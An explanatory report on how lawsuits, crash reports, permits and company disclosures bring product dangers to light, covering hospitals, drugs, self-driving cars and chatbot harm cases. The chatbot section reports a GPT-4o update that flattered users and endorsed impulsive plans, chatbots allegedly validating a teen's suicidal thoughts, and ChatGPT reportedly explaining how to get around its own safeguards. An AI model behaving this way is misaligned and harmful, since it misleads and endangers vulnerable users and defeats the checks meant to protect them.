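Police departments had more to learn from lawsuits, but few tried. *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) examined five that did: the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department and the police in Seattle, Portland, Denver and Chicago. It drew on interviews and thousands of pages of reports by the departments' independent auditors. In Portland, between two-thirds and 90 percent of the claims in lawsuits had never reached the department as complaints. The lawsuits were also more serious. Half alleged excessive force, compared with 15 percent of complaints.

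Portland also provides unusually direct evidence for the critics, because liability gave the city a reason not to find out what its officers had done. A city ordinance prevented internal investigations while a suit was pending. In 2004 the city's police auditor proposed investigating allegations made in lawsuits, and the mayor objected that the findings might lead to higher settlements. Schwartz recounts that the city council sided with the auditor and changed the ordinance.

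*Introspection Through Litigation* (Schwartz, 2015) suggests that organisations learn from lawsuits only if they want to improve, think lawsuits contain useful information and employ people to analyse them. Most hospitals meet these conditions. But when a typical police department is sued, the city's lawyers handle the case, the city pays, and the department doesn't record which officers were sued. An AI developer would normally pay its own damages, but it could also fail to learn from lawsuits if its lawyers kept complaints away from the engineers.

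### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Since 2001 the University of Michigan Health System has told patients about medical errors and offered them compensation. In *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation*, Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that monthly claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000.

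The University of Illinois hospital system later adopted a similar programme. Incident reports nearly doubled and claims halved, and these effects lasted more than seven years, according to PSNet's *The "Seven Pillars" Response*, a summary on a US health agency's website.

Patients in Illinois could still sue, so the results show that reporting can increase a great deal while liability remains in place. They don't show that liability caused the increase, because the programme combined several changes and other things may have changed at the hospital over the same years. A 2024 review, *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, covered five studies of such programmes, most of which found fewer claims. None of the studies measured the most important outcome, whether fewer patients died or were injured.

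*Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) argues that these programmes reveal safety problems better than traditional responses to harm, partly because investigators don't have to wait for litigation. That seems right when a hospital wants to know the truth, but the threat of a lawsuit may be part of why it wants to. Michigan's managers reasoned that legal discovery would bring out the facts eventually, so sharing them early was cheaper. Even with this incentive, hospitals find it difficult to tell patients the truth reliably, according to *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026).

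### Using rules and lawsuits together

Fear of liability is harder to manage when a company doesn't know what the law requires. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, examine a firm that can't predict how much care a court will demand. In a simplified version, the firm chooses how much to spend on safety, *x*, to minimise

*x + p(x) · h · n(x)*

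A firm cannot be certain whether a court will find it negligent after an accident. This uncertainty may lead it to take less care, because it hopes to escape liability, or more care, to improve its chances in court. If the first effect is stronger, negligence law alone produces too little care, and Kolstad and colleagues show that regulation can correct this. When regulation and liability are used together, the minimum care that regulation requires should be below the ideal level.

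An invented example shows why a modest rule can be enough. A firm faces a possible $100 million accident and has three choices:

| Spending on safety | Chance of an accident | Chance a court finds negligence | Firm's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 55% | $22 million | $40 million |
| $10 million | 30% | 50% | $25 million | $40 million |
| $20 million | 15% | 20% | $23 million | $35 million |

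Without regulation, the firm spends nothing. If a rule requires it to spend at least $10 million, its cheapest option is to spend $20 million, which is also best for society. The regulator doesn't have to know the ideal amount, but the rule must prevent the firm from spending almost nothing. A minimum can't help if uncertainty makes firms too cautious.

This argument fits AI fairly well, because courts have decided few cases about what a careful AI developer should do. Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes combining government review before release with product liability afterwards, as the United States does for drugs. Lawsuits give drug companies a reason to keep looking for dangers their trials missed, and the FDA can use what they find to impose new requirements. Until AI has an equivalent of the FDA, Sharkey would rely on product liability to produce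 the information regulators will need to write good rules.

Sharkey also argues that a developer's duties should continue after pre-release testing. For example, a company that learns that people are adapting its image generator to make sexual images of children might have to issue a warning or add safeguards.

The history of drugs gives this proposal only partial support. Clinical trials revealed Vioxx's heart risk before lawsuits did, and lawsuits drove Bendectin, an apparently safe drug, off the market. Sharkey's model also needs courts to treat AI as a product, which the law has traditionally distinguished from a service. Sharkey argues that they should because AI can cause harm on such a large scale.

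### When official approval blocks a lawsuit

Combining lawsuits with pre-release review works only if passing the review doesn't prevent people from suing later. Under US law, federal rules sometimes override state tort claims, which is called preemption. The Supreme Court reached opposite results on preemption in two medical cases a year apart.

Charles Riegel was seriously injured when a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding review of medical devices. A federal statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a successful injury suit would impose such a requirement, so it ruled for Medtronic, the manufacturer.

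Diana Levine lost much of an arm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld her verdict against the company even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. Congress had not passed a law barring such lawsuits over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. In a passage that Sharkey quotes, the Court also reasoned that state lawsuits uncover unknown dangers that the FDA lacks the resources to find.

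A drug company can still defeat a claim by showing that the FDA would have rejected the warning the plaintiff wanted. In 2019 the Court held that this defence works only if the company had fully informed the FDA of the reasons for such a warning. That gives companies a reason to share bad news with the agency, because they lose the defence if they withhold it.

*Riegel* doesn't block lawsuits over every device. In 1996, the Court had allowed suits over devices that reach the market through a quicker review, in which the FDA mainly checks whether a device resembles an older one. People can also sue over approved devices if the company broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty. Federal courts disagree about whether this includes failing to report injuries to the FDA. Allowing such suits would strengthen mandatory reporting, since a company that hid reports could owe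 damages to patients as well as a fine to the government.

A brief check of an AI system before its release would be a poor reason to block lawsuits over the harms it causes. Even a thorough review can't find harms that develop only after months of use, and it may take lawsuits to reveal them.

### Protecting reports or penalising silence

Lawmakers can encourage reporting by keeping reports out of court. This resembles how US aviation regulators waive penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes, but it protects people from plaintiffs instead of officials. Under a 2005 federal law, hospitals can share safety analyses with patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those analyses, though they can still obtain the patient's medical records. One risk manager told Schwartz that this protection let staff discuss a case immediately instead of waiting for the lawsuit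 to end.

Protecting apologies seems to achieve less. In Schwartz's survey, 84 percent of hospitals in states that keep apologies out of court had a policy of apologising for substandard care, compared with 80 percent elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The review *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* describes a study by Ho and Liu, who found that malpractice payments were 13 percent lower in states with apology laws. Patients may have settled for less because they were less angry, or because they had lost useful evidence.

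A safe harbour goes further by protecting companies that meet certain conditions from some or all lawsuits. Ball's plan for private AI governance, for example, would protect developers certified by an approved private body from some claims over misuse by customers. Cahoy proposes limiting liability for drug companies that promptly disclose safety information.

Michigan's broad safe harbour for drugs, which took effect in 1996 and was repealed in 2023, blocked most product liability suits over drugs that the FDA had approved. It made an exception for companies that had withheld important information from the agency or misrepresented it. Such an exception is hard to use, because patients may need discovery to prove that the company hid something, and the safe harbour can end the case before discovery begins. DuPont's concealment of its C8 data came to light only because Tennant's suit went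 ahead.

The law can penalize silence or ignorance instead of rewarding openness. The three approaches can all lead a company to investigate, but victims fare very differently under them. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a chatbot is harmful. If it is, it has already done $90 million of damage and will do another $90 million unless the company fixes it. A $5 million study would show whether the chatbot is harmful, and the fix would cost nothing. Without a study, victims can prove only a third of the damage.

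| Rule | Company's expected cost without the study | Company's expected cost with the study | Most it would pay for the study | Past victims receive if the chatbot is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims can use the study in court | $12 million | $23 million | Nothing | $30 million |
| The study can't be used in court | $12 million | $11 million | $6 million | $30 million |
| Safe harbour for companies that test and fix | $12 million | $5 million | $12 million | Nothing |
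| Courts presume harm if the company didn't test | $36 million | $23 million | $18 million | $90 million |

Under the ordinary rule, the company avoids the study even though it would prevent $18 million of harm on average. Any of the other rules would make the study worthwhile for the company, but only the presumption makes the company willing to spend as much on it as society should want. Victims also receive full compensation under the presumption. Its main disadvantage, which the table doesn't show, is that a company with a harmless product might have to pay for injuries it didn't cause.

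### Europe's new directive and the pending US bills

The European Union has chosen to make withholding information costly for companies. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as an injury.

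Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It must also presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence as required;
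- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

When a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, claimants need only show that a defect likely existed or likely caused the injury, and the court then presumes that it did. Companies can challenge any of these presumptions with their own evidence.

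Breaking a pre-release rule can therefore make a company easier to sue. This will have less effect on high-risk AI systems at first, because the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for them until December 2027 or later. The disclosure duty also covers only evidence that the company already has, so it doesn't force anyone to study a suspected harm. A company may also choose to withhold its documents and lose one case if it expects those documents to help many other claimants.

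The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news publication Transformer, describes three proposals that were pending in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in ways that affect what outsiders would learn:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so a developer would have to satisfy officials first.
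- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would do less to settle how much care the law expects.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials could then see problems that a company might not report. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would seem to cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face.

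None of the three would override stronger state laws, so approval under the MONITOR Act would probably not protect a developer from state lawsuits as FDA approval protected Medtronic. Courts would still have to interpret the final wording.

A separate Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle whether AI counts as a product, but the bill does not provide for review before release. Congress would also have to pass something like the MONITOR Act to create the combination Sharkey recommends.

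## What each channel revealed about automated driving

Automated driving is already subject to permits, mandatory reports and lawsuits, at least in California. The rules differ for two kinds of technology. A self-driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving within certain areas and conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and brake, but a person has to keep watching the road. Federal law doesn't require approval before a company puts either on the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a permit for self-driving cars but not for cars with driver assistance, because a person is still legally the driver.

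### The federal crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving either kind of system. They had one day to report a serious crash, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and is less demanding. It applies to the carmakers, suppliers and robotaxi operators that NHTSA names, of which there were 106 in 2026. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

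| What happened | Self-driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A tow truck took a vehicle away | 5 days | No report |
| Over $1,000 of damage, or less if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| The car did something dangerous but nobody crashed | No report | No report |

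The deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Honda's narrow reading of "notice", which kept many cases out of its early-warning reports on ordinary cars, would not satisfy this order. A company that breaks the order risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

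NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies can ask it to withhold only three items, but these are among the most useful: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. In 2025 Tesla had the written accounts of its robotaxi crashes blacked out, so outsiders could count the crashes but not work out how they happened.

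The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drove, so a company that reports more crashes than a rival may have driven more. Several groups asked NHTSA to collect mileage. The agency refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), calling the order an "early-warning mechanism" that was not designed for comparing companies. It said it could ask for mileage when it investigated. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it means no one else can tell from the reports which cars are safer.

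Even with mileage data, driver-assistance systems would not be comparable, because companies differ in how many crashes they hear about. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may depend on customer complaints. Tesla also misses many crashes; NHTSA found in 2024 that it mostly received data from those in which an airbag or similar device had gone off, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of police-recorded crashes. According to NHTSA's data page, companies have also reported driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones and vice versa.

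### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise later published the findings of Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, including some of those who gave the briefings. The briefers planned to play a video of the whole event. But Fortune (2024) reported that bad internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first two written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order, but included it in the third, which was due after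 30 days.

The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, before the 30-day report was due. The omission came to light fairly quickly because several agencies were looking at the same crash and spoke to each other. An AI developer reporting to a single state office would not face that check.

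Cruise paid $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA over its incomplete reports, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were tiny for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage to the company. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

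The suspension also led Cruise to release the kind of internal evidence that usually takes years of discovery to obtain. Cruise needed to regain officials' trust, so it published a long report that quoted employees' messages. But the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report omitted General Motors' internal discussions, and that Quinn Emanuel's clients included General Motors as well as Cruise. Still, the public learned much more from the report than from the injured woman's claim, which Cruise reportedly settled in private for at least $8 million.

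### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, Insurance Journal reported. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing next to it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

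Her family and Angulo sued Tesla. Their lawyers wanted the car's detailed record of the crash, but Tesla said it could not find one. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that an expert for the plaintiffs had recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer. The data showed that the car had sent the record to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. Tesla then found the record on its servers and said it had made an honest mistake. The plaintiffs used the record to argue that the car had detected the obstacle ahead.

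A crash report would not have revealed this. The reporting order did not exist in 2019, and even today a company could satisfy it with a short description of the crash. Discovering it required someone with access to the wreck and a strong reason to doubt Tesla's answer, much as Lance Cooper's engineer had needed Brooke Melton's ignition switch.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

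The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla. The Chamber objects that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

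### What officials already knew about Autopilot

The National Transportation Safety Board, which can't order recalls, had warned about Autopilot's design before the trial. In a 2017 report on a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida, it found that the system had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods, and it urged carmakers to prevent people from using such systems on roads they weren't designed for. Tesla had not done this when McGee drove through Key Largo, and the plaintiffs emphasized this failure.

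NHTSA had investigated the same 2016 crash and closed its case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It also reported that crashes per mile had fallen by almost 40 percent after Tesla added automatic steering. A small research firm, Quality Control Systems, sued to get the underlying data, which Tesla had supplied and wanted to keep confidential. In February 2019 the firm showed that more than half of the cars had no recorded mileage for when the steering software was installed. Among the 5,714 cars with complete data, the crash rate had risen by 59 percent after installation. Those cars may not have been typical, so the increase doesn't show that automatic steering caused more crashes. But the data didn't support NHTSA's 40 percent figure either, and this came to light only through a lawsuit over public records.

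NHTSA opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed the case in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. It immediately opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked.

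NHTSA therefore established the pattern first. The recall came 20 months before the verdict, but more than four years after Benavides died. The lawsuit could not have shown jurors how often Autopilot crashes, but it added a detailed account of one crash and evidence about how Tesla had handled the data. That evidence included the fact that Tesla had a record it said it couldn't find, which officials could not have learned from 956 crash summaries.

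### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo owns its cars and monitors them constantly, so it can notice dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. In April 2026 one of its empty cars drove onto a flooded road, which led to a recall, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*. By contrast, General Motors recalled its ignition switch only after more than a decade and many deaths.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology of how its cars kept driving into freeway construction zones after the company had tried to fix the problem. Six cars did so in Phoenix on two days in April, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, decided on a recall in June, updated its software and began to resume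 freeway service on 25 June.

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Three cars entered a construction closure on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and a video of it spread on social media.

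The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV as calling the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo said nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit in the construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV has given no timeline for that.

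The state took six days to act after the construction-zone incident on 5 November, but almost six months after the similar incidents in May. The longer delay was partly because the state let the company try its own remedy first, which seems fair when no one has been injured.

A week after the ban, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo had no software fix yet. The other concerned police directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) adds that NHTSA is checking a 2025 recall meant to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations happened after that update. These cases suggest that officials should keep counting incidents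 after a software recall rather than assume it solved the problem, even though an update can reach every car within days.

### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo's overall safety depends on its crashes per mile, which the freeway incidents don't measure. Waymo calculates this rate by combining its federal crash reports with mileage it publishes voluntarily. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. By that estimate, human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes over the same distance.

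The human figure is partly an estimate, because people don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes.

Other limits matter more:

- The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82 percent figure can't answer the DMV's concern.
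- It includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day.
- At the national average, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance, too few for a reliable comparison of fatal crashes.

Waymo also chose the methods, although it has published them in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. In San Francisco the reduction was only 35 percent, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures don't contradict each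 other, because they cover different types of crashes and different periods, but the gap is a good reason not to quote a single number for the cars' safety.

The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* left other companies out of its crash-rate comparison because only Waymo's mileage was available. The researchers also had to classify crashes by reading the written accounts, a method they call "unsustainable" as the number of incidents grows. NHTSA expects about 9,100 new reports a year. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that IIHS considers federal monitoring inadequate for a large expansion of driverless cars.

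### Who could stop the cars

California could take Cruise off the road in three weeks and Waymo off the freeways in six days because both companies needed its permission to operate. Tesla needed no such permit for Autopilot, so the DMV could threaten only its licences to make and sell cars. It did so over how Tesla advertised the system, in a case that ran from 2022 to 2026.

The permits were less useful for finding the danger. Waymo's permit had allowed driverless freeway trips, so the approval process had not caught the problem with construction zones. Lawsuits would not have revealed it either, since nobody was injured, and the federal order does not cover a car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing. The problem came to light through Waymo's own monitoring, its duty to tell NHTSA about safety defects, and a video of one incident.

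NHTSA rejected proposals to require reports of near misses in May 2026, the same month that seven Waymo cars drove into the Bay Area construction zone. Such reports would add to companies' workload, as NHTSA said, but Waymo was already recording these events. It began reviewing each of the April and May construction-zone entries by the next day, with one exception. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give it another chance to ask for near misses and mileage.

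## What each channel revealed about harm from chatbots

Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before any US law required their makers to test them for psychological harm or report it. The first warnings therefore came mostly from families and journalists. Families could tell which product to suspect, so the lawsuits came quickly compared with those over asbestos or ignition switches. Evidence from inside the companies has taken much longer to appear.

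### The Character.AI cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the service's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into an intense, sexualised relationship and had failed to refer him for help when he wrote about suicide.

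Sewell's mother filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* 237 days after his death. Seven months later, in May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the suit. It settled before trial in January 2026, almost two years after his death, along with several other families' suits. The terms were not disclosed. By then the public had read some of Sewell's conversations, which his mother already had in her possession, but no jury had seen what the company's staff knew about the risk.

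In the 2025 ruling, the court assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage, so it did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. It did provisionally settle two legal points. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. The court was also not prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

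Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Her parents sued Character.AI 22 months later, in September 2025. Measuring detection lag from Garcia's case alone would therefore start the count three months too late. An earlier death may still come to light, since a family has to look at the conversations before it can suspect the chatbot.

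### Adam Raine and the California cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, 137 days after his death, in what their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), describes as the first wrongful death case against the company. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made their son psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that no one stepped in.

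OpenAI answered in November 2025 that the complaint quoted the conversations selectively, that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use. OpenAI gave the court fuller transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check how much the missing context changes.

Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times over several months and still give some terrible replies. To judge its overall behaviour, someone would have to read the whole record and tally how it responded each time Adam mentioned suicide, including late in long conversations.

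The Raines later also alleged that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its rules on suicide before Adam died, citing successive versions of the company's published guidelines for its models. This evidence about the company's decisions was already public. Discovery could show why OpenAI changed the guidelines and whether staff objected.

That stage has moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 a judge agreed to combine twelve suits against OpenAI in one proceeding, JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines and one other plaintiff opposed it. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. During the pause the lawyers still had to discuss existing discovery disputes in good faith, but they couldn't ask a judge to resolve them or keep litigating whether the complaints were legally adequate.

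By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the cases. He approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers and warned them to avoid delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the parties still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service, which would put it outside product liability law, though the families could still sue for negligence.

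Coordination may eventually produce more evidence, because one set of lawyers can search OpenAI's files for all the plaintiffs. But it delayed the Raines' case, the oldest of the twelve. Some plaintiffs may learn more in federal court, where a judge refused in April to put a suit over a murder and suicide on hold for the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

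Discovery may also explain less about a chatbot than it did about GM's ignition switch, which an engineer could take apart. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that developers don't know precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. OpenAI's files can show how the company trained and tested GPT-4o and which warnings it received, but they may not show why the model gave Adam a particular reply.

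### The states' suits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. These are public enforcement cases, in which a state accuses a company of breaking state law, so the states don't have to be victims themselves.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of a kind of false advertising, telling parents and others that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm range from encouraging suicide and delusions to bad tax advice.

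A state making this kind of claim may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. It can focus on what OpenAI knew and told the public, which documents can show. Attorneys general can often also demand records before suing. Kentucky, which sued Character Technologies, cited company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

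The eight October suits shouldn't count as eight independent findings, because the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Much of the evidence was also already public, including whistleblower statements and OpenAI's account of the break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. In August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter safeguards and parental controls, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). No court has yet ruled whether OpenAI misled anyone.

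### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. Later in February the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had debated whether to alert the police about the first account, but the company had decided not to.

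Families of seven victims sued 78 days after the shooting, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting an account it had flagged for "gun violence activity and planning" (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more people who had been present, including students and teachers, sued in September, accusing OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety (Bond, 2026). The province of British Columbia also sued that month.

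The ban and the decision not to call the police are not in dispute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the police. It is still unclear whether the law required a warning and whether one would have prevented the shooting. In a separate suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

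CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes a 3 December ruling in which Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and a US law on stored communications. Corley noted that the police hadn't asked for secrecy and that British Columbia opposed it. She also found that OpenAI hadn't shown that the US law covers ChatGPT.

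She set the release for 8 December, almost ten months after the shooting. The release will leave out passages with tactical advice or guidance on making weapons. She refused to redact possible sexual content, because how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a troubled minor is a central issue in the case.

Mother Jones had already published some of the conversations in September and November, reporting that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting a shooting as fiction. Corley reasoned that many of the messages being public already weighed against sealing everything, so the leaks made the official release easier to justify. The conversations will show what ChatGPT wrote, but not how OpenAI's staff decided against calling the police.

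### What came from journalists, OpenAI and researchers

Journalists had linked a death to a chatbot long before Garcia sued. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported, using messages shared by his widow, that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Families would have needed years of litigation to get a document like that, if they could get it at all.

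OpenAI has disclosed two things that outsiders could hardly have found on their own. One concerns an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, a tendency called sycophancy. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The company explained how the update had passed its checks. Its standard tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to launch. It said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made the problem worse. Adam Raine died two weeks before this release, so the update can't have caused his death, although his parents allege that earlier versions of the model were sycophantic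 too.

In the other disclosure, in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was around 1.2 million people. OpenAI also said that its latest model gave 52 percent fewer undesirable answers in such conversations than GPT-4o did. The company chose the definitions and graded its own model, with help from clinicians, so the improvement is less certain than the scale of the problem.

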